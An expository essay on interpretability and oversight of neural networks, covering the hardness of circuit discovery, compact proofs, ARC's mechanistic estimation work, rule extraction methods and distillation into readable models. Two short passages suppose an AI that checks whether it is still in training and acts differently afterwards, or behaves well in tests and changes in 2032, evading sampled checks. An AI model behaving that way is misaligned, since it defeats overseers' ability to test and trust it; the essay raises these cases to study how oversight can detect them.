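The proof turns a known puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find four guests at a party who all know one another, given a list of who knows whom. The network has one neuron per guest, one per pair who know each other, and two more. It has a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons (four for the guests, six for the pairs among them, and the extra two) exactly when such a group exists. A fast method for finding the smallest sufficient circuit in any network would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly for groups of any size.

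Finding circuits remains hard even when the search is limited to small ones. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2 × 10²⁷ sets of 12 neurons, too many to check one by one. Checking every set takes time that grows as a power of the network's size, and if a second unproved conjecture is true, no method can keep that power from rising as the circuits get larger. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast methods that find a circuit arbitrarily close to the minimum size, or always within a fixed number of neurons of it.

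These results concern the worst case. The networks in the proof encode puzzles and were not trained to do anything. A network trained on loan records may have a regular structure that makes its circuits much easier to find, and researchers can often use a circuit that is somewhat larger than necessary. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), a longer paper by the same three researchers, shows that some more modest questions about circuits can be answered quickly. If the conjectures hold, the theorems rule out a general-purpose tool that quickly finds the smallest circuit in any network. A company that claims to have found the smallest circuit in its model would therefore have to explain what is special about the model.

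Checking a proposed description can also be hard. For example, an analyst may want to know whether any applicant with an income below some level could get a score above zero. Questions of this form are NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, so an analyst who has found a plausible rule may be unable to prove that the network always follows it. But Golea's result about data weakens one argument for avoiding networks, because learning the best rules without a network is also NP-hard.

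### Does a network that generalises have a short description?

The case for optimism is Lucius Bushnaq's argument from the fact that networks work on inputs they have never seen. A counting argument gives the idea a precise form. At most 2ᵇ networks have a description of b bits. Any one of them that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has a probability below 0.99ᵐ of getting m random examples all right. So:

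chance that any such bad network fits all m examples ≤ 2ᵇ × 0.99ᵐ

If b is 1,000, about 70,000 examples push this chance below 5%, and a network that fits them all is very probably right on at least 99% of new inputs. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, b is 16 million, and the same assurance would take about 1.1 billion examples. Image classifiers with millions of weights often do well after training on far fewer images. Something must limit which networks training can produce, and a natural guess is that training favours networks with short descriptions.

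The inequality shows that a short description leads to success on new inputs. The optimist needs the reverse, that success on new inputs implies a short description, and this does not follow. Nearest-neighbor prediction stores all its training examples and gives each new case the answer of the most similar one. It often does well on new cases, yet its description is as long as the training data. A trained network could work partly this way.

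Memorised facts set a firmer limit. Suppose a language model knows the birth dates of a million people born within the same century. Each date takes about 15 bits, so the whole list takes about 15 million bits, and if the dates follow no pattern, no program can store them in much less. The blog post *ARC's research agenda* summarises a related problem raised by David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). Matolcsi pointed out that it is a brute fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". A program that searches for explanations but cannot recognise such facts will either waste effort on them or overlook something that does have an explanation.

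The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to specify exactly how short an explanation has to be. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts the bits of surprise in an explanation, where one bit is the outcome of a yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way. It calls a network fully understood if the explanation's total is no larger than the number of bits that training used to select the weights.

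One analysis of a 10-weight network that handles lists of two numbers went through the network's linear pieces one at a time. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights took 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four of the pieces took 4 more, and confirming that two coefficients nearly cancel in the remaining two pieces took about 22. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of information training put into the weights. The explanation also predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. In a deeper network, the same procedure would fail the test, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon contain more bits than the weights.

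The researchers believe they more or less understand a network with 32 weights, but they do not understand one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out that 5 of its 16 hidden neurons each track a maximum over part of the list. They then extended this idea to build their own network, which has 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. They could therefore have replaced the trained network with a more accurate one, even though they could not explain most of the original. Rudin's argument ties replacing a network to explaining it, but this example separates the two. People can make a network unnecessary by learning one good idea from it, but an overseer can learn little from the replacement about what the original would have done.

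Even a short, readable program may not let anyone predict what a system will do. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay, argues that an advanced AI acting in a complicated environment will probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can predict its behaviour faster than running it. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position in a million years without simulating every day in between, but ecologists usually have no such shortcut for ecosystems. The essay concludes that studying a network's internals in detail is unlikely to improve much on careful trials.

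A commenter replied that people often need only a coarse prediction. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might discover that an AI checks whether it is still in training and behaves differently if it is not. The essay's author accepts that coarse predictions can be reliable but expects them to be narrow. The essay argues by analogy with biology and does not prove that any trained network is irreducible. Even if the essay is right, an overseer deciding whether to withdraw a system may need only one narrow prediction.

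### What agreement with a surrogate guarantees

A surrogate that is not exact can still support a guarantee about the network. Suppose that a lender's rule is never to approve anyone under 18, and that a readable surrogate S obeys this rule on every input. Whenever the network N approves a 17-year-old, S declines the same person, so the two disagree. If e is the share of inputs on which they disagree, then:

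share of inputs on which N breaks the rule ≤ e

The 90% agreement in Rudin's example gives a weak guarantee. Over a million decisions, the network could break the rule up to 100,000 times. It might also never break the rule, since the disagreements could all concern adults. If the lender knows that only 2,000 of the million applicants were under 18, the maximum drops to 2,000.

For a rule this simple, the lender could check the network's decisions directly and block the bad ones without a surrogate. The surrogate becomes useful when there are many rules, because a single measurement of e covers every rule that S obeys, including rules nobody has thought of yet. For a rule that compares two applicants, such as treating people alike when they differ only in home district, the bound is 2e, because the network could err on either applicant. This bound holds only if both applicants in each pair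 resemble the people in the test.

In practice the lender has to estimate e from a sample. Suppose that the network and the surrogate agree on all of 3,000 randomly chosen cases. If they really disagreed on 0.1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the lender can be 95% confident that e is at most about 0.1%, or 1,000 cases in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million test cases without a disagreement. The lender also has to finish the surrogate before drawing the test cases, since a surrogate adjusted to fit them would agree with the network on those cases even if it disagreed on many others.

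The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the test. For example, the network might wrongly approve minors who apply through a mobile app, and these might make up 0.05% of past applications. A random sample of 3,000 has more than one chance in five of missing them all. If the lender then advertises the app to school leavers and the share rises to 5%, the network will break the rule 50,000 times in a million decisions, fifty times the supposed maximum. In general, if no kind of input becomes more than c times as common, the bound rises from e to c × e. For a kind of input that never occurred before, c is infinite, so the test provides no useful bound.

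A low average failure rate doesn't protect against an adversary. A 17-year-old who discovers the flaw in the app can use it every time and tell friends about it. The network might also behave well in tests and badly later. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, considers a model that changes its behaviour in 2032. No sample of inputs from earlier years would reveal the change, and a surrogate fitted to those inputs would match the model perfectly on them.

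### Proofs about a network that stays in use

To go beyond sampling, researchers have to use what they know about the network's internals. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned explanations of small transformers into proofs about their accuracy. The researchers trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

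The explanation is short. An attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1, so the largest usually dominates, and the head copies that number to the output. The explanation is slightly wrong because it leaves out the other parts of the network, including those that record the order of the numbers, which have a very small effect.

A proof in this setting combines an argument with a calculation on the weights to guarantee a minimum accuracy. The calculation assigns any parts the explanation leaves out the values that would reduce accuracy most, then counts the answers that are still correct. This addresses Scott Emmons's objection about the part that nobody understands, because the guarantee already allows for that part, although the guaranteed minimum is lower as a result.

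The team wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use the explanation to different degrees. The table gives averages for four of them.

| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the paths through the network and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
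| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of each number | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a more careful way of adding two effects | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Running the network on every possible input requires no understanding of it, but soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. The team could do this only for inputs of up to four numbers. Separating the paths cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Further reductions in work are smaller and weaken the guarantee more.

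The two proofs in the lower half of the table show how better understanding can raise a guarantee without more computation. A quick proof can bound the sum of two effects that depend on the same number by taking the worst value of each separately. But the worst values may occur at different numbers, so the proof allows for a combination that can never occur. The researchers knew that one of the effects varied a lot with the shared number and hardly at all with anything else. They moved its average into the other calculation, and the guarantee doubled.

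Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the quantities one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour. The proof that runs every input leaves about a billion, one for each possible answer to each input. Separating the paths leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave about 8,000 or fewer. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be higher when the explanation was more faithful to the network, meaning that the network's attention came closer to depending on size alone.

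The main obstacle was that small errors could add up. The attention calculation multiplies four tables of numbers. When the team simplified each table, the actual error in the result stayed small, but the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger, so the guarantee fell to almost nothing. The researchers suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. This would be a serious problem for large models, which have many layers in which errors could combine. The networks in this experiment had one layer and one attention head, and the proofs taught the team nothing fundamentally new about them.

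*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for grading explanations found by other means, because a vague or wrong explanation leads to a longer proof or a weaker guarantee. It lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) on the method. A compact proof does not replace the network, and its guarantee applies to the network itself. Changing inputs remain a problem, because one can infer little about lists that an adversary picks from an average over all lists of four numbers.

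### Estimating behaviour without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, now looks for good estimates instead of worst-case guarantees. Its *Competing with sampling* explains the aim with an invented example. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸, and an overseer who only ran the system would need about 10¹⁸ trials to find this out. An overseer who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million trials in all, and multiply the results.

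ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network and does not assume that observed cases are typical. For example, a network with yes-or-no inputs might output 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Someone who treated those inputs as a representative sample would conclude that the network nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic method that starts from an estimate of zero and has found no reason for the pattern would change its estimate only for those hundred inputs and leave it at zero for the rest. This avoids the mistake of the lender who never sampled the app, even though disregarding the pattern seems perverse.

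The Center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that every network has an explanation from which a mechanistic method can do at least as well as sampling. Given as much computing time as it takes to run the network on n random inputs, the method should achieve:

average squared error ≤ variance of the network's output / n

ARC allows the explanation to be as long as the list of weights, up to a constant factor. To stop it from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the method to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC does not expect people to read these explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. A program would use them to calculate the estimates. A reply to the forum post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives the hoped-for size as roughly a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network.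 An explanation of that size has room for memorised facts, but it is not the short description that Bushnaq hoped for.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported its clearest success so far in 2026, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The paper describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running the network. It starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages, variances and correlations, and uses the weights to work out how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes as accurate as sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the outputs, while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was even greater for rare events. Sampling N inputs is almost useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in N. With a similar amount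 of arithmetic, the method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than one in N.

These networks had random weights, like networks before training. Training creates patterns that the method does not track, and extending the method to trained networks is an open problem. *Low probability estimation* reports that in earlier experiments by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on trained transformers of one to four layers, methods that used the weights beat simple sampling but lost to the best methods that only ran the model. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match even simple sampling on the 432-weight network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

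The Alignment Research Center (ARC) nevertheless intends its work to apply to large models. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) proposes estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimate would be calculated from the weights of the model in use. An overseer could act on it, but would have to trust the program that produced it without being able to read the explanation behind the estimate.

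## Experiments in extracting rules from trained networks

Researchers have extracted readable rules from trained networks since 1988, so Rudin's dilemma can be compared with a long record of experiments. Gallant, who began this work, used a network as the knowledge base of an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialist field. The network produced the advice, and the extracted rules only explained it to the user. Later researchers extracted rules that could make predictions on their own, and tested whether they predicted as well as the network.

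### Rules from individual neurons

Decompositional methods treat each neuron as a small rule. In many early networks, a neuron's output was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Such a neuron is on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, so the analyst has to find the combinations of inputs that push the sum over it. Ten yes-or-no inputs have about a thousand combinations, and thirty have about a billion. Even with strict limits on the search, the results could be unreadable. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes an earlier method that allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

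Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik noticed that many such rules were variations on one pattern. If any three of four conditions switch a neuron on, an ordinary list needs four rules, but "at least 3 of these 4" covers them all. Their method looks directly for these M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M out of N conditions are true. It has six steps:

1. Group the links into each neuron so that links with similar weights are together.
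2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Delete the groups that make no difference to whether the neuron is on.
4. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, since the earlier steps may have introduced errors.
5. Write each neuron as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Simplify the rule, if possible, so that the weights disappear.

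*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Towell and Shavlik, gives a small example of a neuron with seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have an average weight of 6.1, and the other four average 1.1. The four weak links add at most 4.4. With one of A, C and F on, the sum is at most 10.5, which is below the threshold, and with two on it is at least 12.2, which is above it. The weak links can never change the outcome, so the method deletes them and the neuron becomes "on if at least 2 of A, C and F are true".

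This rule is readable only if A, C and F mean something. Towell and Shavlik made sure of that by translating biologists' rules into a starting network with one neuron for each term. They then trained the network on examples and extracted the corrected rules, assuming that training had not changed what the neurons stood for. Their method does not work on a network that starts from random weights.

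One task was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The biologists' rules were so strict that none of the 106 examples satisfied them, although half were promoters. The trained network had about 3,000 links, and the method reduced it to nine rules. On new sequences, the extracted rules did about as well as the networks they came from, and better than the rules that three other programs had learned or corrected without a network. A search through combinations of inputs gave 322 rules on average, with 1,582 conditions, and these were less accurate.

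By this measure the network had become unnecessary, but the rules were a poor guide to its mistakes. On a second DNA task, they matched the network on 93% of the training examples. They agreed with it 95% of the time when it was right, but only 31% of the time when it was wrong. On promoters, they reproduced 10% of the network's errors. Leaving out most of the errors is an advantage if the rules are meant to replace the network. But someone who has to oversee the network needs to know about its errors, and will find few of them in the rules despite the high overall fidelity.

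Towell and Shavlik think the rules avoid these errors because extraction deletes many weak links, some of which reflect accidents in the training data. In earlier tests, the promoter rules had been more accurate than the network. When they changed the training to make it less sensitive to such accidents, the network matched the rules, whose accuracy hardly changed.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

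In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik used the pedagogical approach in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their program, TREPAN, uses the network as an oracle, submitting examples and building a decision tree from the network's answers without examining its weights. A program that learns a tree from data alone divides its examples at every branch, so the lower branches may be based on only a few. TREPAN can generate as many new examples as it needs and use the network to label them.

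The program first runs the network on the training examples and records the network's answers in place of the correct ones. It then decides which end point of the tree to extend, using this score:

priority = share of inputs that reach the end point × (1 − fidelity there)

Suppose 40% of inputs reach one end point, where the tree matches the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches half the time. Their scores, the share of inputs multiplied by the rate of disagreement, are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN extends the less frequently reached one first. This best-first growth lets a tree of limited size cover the most important disagreements.

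To choose the next question, TREPAN collects at least 1,000 examples that reach the end point. If the training data contain too few, it generates more that are consistent with the answers to the questions higher up the tree. It then finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's answers and tries adding conditions to turn it into an m-of-n question, such as "are at least two of these three symptoms present?"

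TREPAN stops extending a branch once it has established, with 95% confidence, that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs that reach that point. In the experiments, it also stopped when the whole tree had 15 questions. This limit keeps the tree readable, but imitating a complicated network with high fidelity may require a much larger tree.

TREPAN invents examples by drawing each value separately from the range seen in the training data, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year payment history. Part of its decision tree may then describe how the network handles such cases.

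Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on data about heart disease in 303 patients, promoters in 468 DNA sequences, protein-coding regions in 20,000 DNA sequences, and the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress. They compared it with C4.5, a standard method, and ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n questions like TREPAN's. Both of these programs learn trees from the data alone. All figures are percentages on test cases.

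| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 95.9 |

The extracted tree beat both other trees on every data set, although the gain on promoters was not statistically significant. The form of the questions can't explain this, because ID2-of-3 uses the same form. The extracted trees also had fewer questions. On protein coding, TREPAN's tree had 10, compared with 155 in C4.5's.

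For heart disease, then, the readable tree extracted from the network was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the one C4.5 found in the same data. This supports Rudin's view that good readable models often exist, although this one was found using a network. A hospital could then have deleted the network and used the tree, but the tree was 2.7 percentage points less accurate, which means about 8 more wrong diagnoses among the 303 patients. A better program for learning trees might have found an equally good one without a network, so the experiment shows that the network helped but not that it was necessary.

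Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, later found the same pattern in an evaluation on 16 data sets, with extracted trees more accurate than trees learned directly. Löfström and Johansson also cite many studies in which the extracted model was more accurate than the one learned directly.

The table also gives a way to estimate how many of the network's mistakes the heart disease tree shared. There are two possible diagnoses, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 5.9% of patients, and the network's accuracy is 2.7 points higher:

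network right, tree wrong = (5.9 + 2.7) / 2 = 4.3%

network wrong, tree right = (5.9 − 2.7) / 2 = 1.6%

The heart disease network is wrong about 15.5% of patients. The tree is right about only 1.6% of all patients where the network is wrong, so it shares about nine in ten of the network's mistakes. On promoters, the tree shares only four in ten. The heart disease tree is the better guide to its network's failures, but it would be nearly useless as a second opinion, because the tree and the network are right 85.2% of the time when they agree, and the network alone is right 84.5% of the time.

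### A better model or a better account of the network

Zhou's proof that fidelity and accuracy can conflict needs only one new test case that the network gets wrong. If the rules copy the network's answer, their accuracy falls, and if they give the correct answer, their fidelity falls. The original loan rule matched the network on 9 of 10 applicants and was right about 8. Add an eleventh applicant about whom the network is wrong:

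| Rule's answer for applicant 11 | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the network | 10/11 = 0.91 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| Correct | 9/11 = 0.82 | 9/11 = 0.82 |

Zhou concluded that researchers had been mixing up two aims. Some use a network to find an accurate model that people can read. They should ignore fidelity, which is how closely the rules match the network's outputs, because copying its errors doesn't help them. Others want to know how a particular network behaves, and they should ignore the accuracy of the rules, since rules that correct the network's errors misdescribe it.

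This distinction answers part of Rudin's argument. A gap between the rules and the network is a reason to distrust the rules only if someone uses them to explain the network. An overseer does use them that way, and so needs high fidelity, especially where the network fails. The overseer also needs to know the correct answers, because even with a perfect description of the network, they could not tell which of its decisions are mistakes.

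In lending, the two aims are easy to confuse. Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003), in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, studied how lenders could use extracted rules. Their earlier paper, *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* (2001), compared four extraction methods on three real sets of credit data. Three of the methods, including TREPAN, produced very concise rules or trees that predicted well. Baesens and colleagues suggested presenting the rules as a decision table, which a loan officer can use without any knowledge of networks. For the original loan rule, the table would be:

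| Income at least €30,000? | At most one missed payment? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | decline |
| no | either | decline |

Baesens and colleagues proposed such tables as a basis for expert systems, and also hoped that the rules would help experts explain the network's decisions. A lender who decides by the table can give every applicant the real reason for the decision. But if the network decides and the lender consults the table only for an explanation, the table offers no reason for refusing an applicant such as number 9, whom the network declined but the table would approve.

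### Rules that cover only part of a network

An incomplete set of rules can still be true of the network. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun extracted rules and proved that the network obeys them. The network predicted a robot arm's position from its joint angles. The arm stood on a table, so some combinations of angles would have driven it into the tabletop.

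Sebastian Thrun's method tries to prove rules such as "if the joint angles lie within these ranges, the position is safe" by contradiction. It assumes that the angles lie within the ranges but the network's output is "unsafe". It then works out which activations each neuron could have under these assumptions, going back and forth through the layers and narrowing the possibilities each time. If a neuron has no possible activation left, the assumptions contradict each other, so the rule holds for every position in the ranges. The method begins with a single arm position and widens the ranges for as long as the proof succeeds.

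Some of the resulting rules were simple and general. One classed a position as safe whenever the second joint was at no more than 90.5° and the third at no more than 27.3°, whatever the other three joints were doing. It covered 17.1% of all positions. But each further gain took many more rules:

| Number of rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
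| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The uncovered positions lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The boundary is curved and each rule covers a box-shaped region, so no finite number of rules can fill the space exactly. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that arbitrary networks would ever have compact and accurate rule sets.

Thrun's rules avoid one of the two problems in Rudin's dilemma. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong about the network in unknown places, but these rules match the network wherever they apply, and the operator can see where they apply. The operator could let the arm move freely through positions that a rule classifies as safe and require a separate check everywhere else. The network would stay in use, and even ten rules would help somewhat. However, the proofs cover only the network, so if it is wrong about where the arm will go,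 a rule can describe the network correctly and still let the arm hit the table.

### Errors found by a failed extraction

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted a different kind of description, a finite automaton, from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, each time updating a list of numbers called its state. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it moves between a fixed set of states. A table lists the next state for each combination of current state and symbol, and the automaton accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, an automaton with two states can check whether a string contains an even number of zeros.

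Their program uses L*, a learning procedure from 1987 that needs answers to two kinds of question. One is whether the network accepts a particular string, which the program settles by running the network. The other is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every possible string. The researchers think that this question is probably too hard to answer exactly, so the program approximates the answer in the following way:

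1. It draws up a rough map of the network by treating large groups of its states as equivalent.
2. It looks for a string on which the map and the proposed automaton disagree.
3. It runs the network on that string to see which of them is wrong.
4. If the automaton is wrong, L* uses the string to build a better one. If the map is wrong, the program divides one of its groups.

The process ends when the map and the automaton agree. Their agreement does not prove that either matches the network, and in one experiment the program stopped too early, with a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. But every counterexample the program reports against an automaton is a real disagreement with the network.

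The method worked well on simple languages. It recovered seven standard test languages from the networks that had learned them, in less than two seconds each. In 36 of 54 further experiments with randomly generated automata, it recovered exactly the language the researchers had trained the network on.

Weiss and colleagues also trained a network to recognise strings with balanced parentheses. It classified all of the roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each counterexample led to an automaton that could handle one more level of nesting, until the extraction method reached eight levels. The method then found a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepted. The network had learned something close to the intended rule, with exceptions that no training example had revealed.

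One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the program found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It found more errors of the same kind, but it never found a good automaton. After about three minutes it produced one with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings, and then it ran out of time. When the researchers replaced the search for counterexamples with random sampling, they found no errors in 400 seconds.

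The extraction failed completely as a way to replace the network, but it exposed a fault that the test of 2,000 strings had missed. The researchers had made the invalid addresses for both training and testing by altering valid ones, so the test set was a poor check on other kinds of string. An overseer who learned about "25.net" would have good reason to withdraw the network, even without knowing what function it had learned. The finding was easy to interpret because people know that an email address needs an @ sign. A surprising decision by a lending system may not be a mistake, so somebody has to investigate it.

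### Why rules did not displace networks

Craven and Shavlik's *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999) argued that rule extraction had not made the impact it should have after nearly a decade of active research. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers describing 81 different methods. It found that work surged in the 1990s, declined, and then revived as interest in interpretability returned. Most of the methods suit networks with no more than three hidden layers.

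Deep networks are a problem for decompositional methods, which describe each layer in terms of the layer before it and then have to combine these descriptions into rules about the inputs. Suppose that each neuron has five alternative rules with three conditions each, and that every condition refers to a neuron in the previous layer. One layer gives 5 rules for the output. With two layers, each condition can hold in 5 ways, so there can be up to 5 × 5³ = 625 rules. With three layers, the number can reach 5 × 625³, or about 1.2 billion. Many of these rules may be redundant, but the program has to identify them. If the rules for each neuron are only approximate, the errors can also accumulate from layer to layer.

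Newer methods deal with part of this problem. DeepRED, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe, approximates the neurons in a deep network with decision trees and merges the results. Later programs merge rules as they go, or avoid running times that grow exponentially with depth. Faster extraction does not shorten the final list of rules, though, and according to the survey, researchers have paid too little attention to removing redundant ones.

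Decompositional methods also assume that individual neurons correspond to meaningful concepts, but superposition often makes this false. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the rules may need to be written in terms of patterns across groups of neurons. Research on features explores the same idea.

Raw inputs create a separate difficulty, which also affects querying methods. An image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 brightness values, and a radiologist learns nothing from a rule such as "pixel 20,153 is darker than 0.4". If the patient moves slightly, the same shadow falls on different pixels and the rule no longer applies. A readable rule would have to use concepts such as shadows or edges. The network forms these in its hidden layers, so someone has to find them there first.

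For deep networks, El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommend methods that use only inputs and outputs, as TREPAN does, because these work with any architecture. The recommendation is most useful where the inputs are few and meaningful, as in credit scoring. Researchers continue to develop rule extraction for such data, and some now apply it to large collections of decision trees as well as to networks.

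The language model whose weights Moonshot AI released in November 2026 has almost a billion times as many parameters as the promoter network had links. A program like TREPAN could query it, but a decision tree that tests which word is in position 412 would be no more readable than one that tests pixels. Researchers who study such models mostly look for features and circuits rather than rules, and some use language models to write programs that reproduce much smaller networks. They still have to work out what the parts of a network mean, which Towell and Shavlik avoided doing by building networks out of rules.

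## Readable models trained to copy or match a network

Since TREPAN, researchers have trained many other readable models to copy networks. To find out whether the network contributed anything, they can train the same kind of model on the data alone and compare it with the copy. They can also skip the copying and compare a readable model's performance directly with the network's.

### Copying a network's probabilities

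TREPAN learned only from the network's final answers. Most distillation now uses the probabilities that the network assigns to every possible answer, which researchers call soft targets. A network for reading handwritten digits produces a score z for each digit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of digit k = exp(zₖ / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all digits)

The number τ is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. The table uses invented scores for an image of a 3 and ignores the other seven digits.

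| Digit | Score | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

A student that saw only the correct label would learn that the image is a 3. From the soft targets it can also learn that this 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 5, and a higher temperature gives such similarities more influence. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, as:

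loss = −τ² × (sum of pₖ × log qₖ over all digits)

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at temperature τ. The loss is smallest when p and q match. Developers often add a second term that rewards correct answers, which pulls the student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, applied this idea to a tree. At each branching point, the tree multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of going right. Each end point holds a fixed probability for every digit. Small changes to the weights change the output gradually, so training can adjust the whole tree at once, as it does with a network. The training targets combined the network's probabilities with the correct labels.

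| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree copied from the network | Same tree trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Capital letters, described by numerical measurements | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Results of Connect Four games | not reported | 80.60% | 78.63% |

Copying the network helped the tree in every case. It closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network on digits, and about a sixth on letters. But on the standard digit test of 10,000 images, the network made 79 mistakes and the tree trained to copy it made 324, so replacing the network with the tree would produce about four times as many errors.

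The digit tree is also harder to read than a loan rule. It makes eight decisions about each image, and each decision depends on a weight for every pixel. People can display each decision's weights as a picture. One decision near the bottom of the tree only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its picture shows the two places where extra ink would close a 3 into an 8. Frosst and Hinton learned something about Connect Four from their tree for that game, because its first branch separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

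### Copying a policy

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to every situation. Policies are hard to copy because a wrong action changes what happens next, so a copy can end up in situations that the original never encountered. Some differences between the copy's actions and the original's also matter much more than others.

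Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove by example that a copy of a policy can have high fidelity and still fail completely. Their example works like a corridor with a staircase near the left end that leads to a prize, and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The original policy walks left and takes the stairs. A copy that always walks left agrees with the original everywhere except at the stairs but wins nothing, while a copy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but wins nearly as much as the original.

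Their program, VIPER, deals with both problems as follows:

1. It lets the network play and records each situation with the network's action.
2. It gives each situation a weight, equal to the reward expected after the network's action minus the reward expected after the worst possible action.
3. It draws a training set in which situations with large weights appear more often, and fits a decision tree to it.
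4. It lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, adds these to the data and fits a new tree.
5. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

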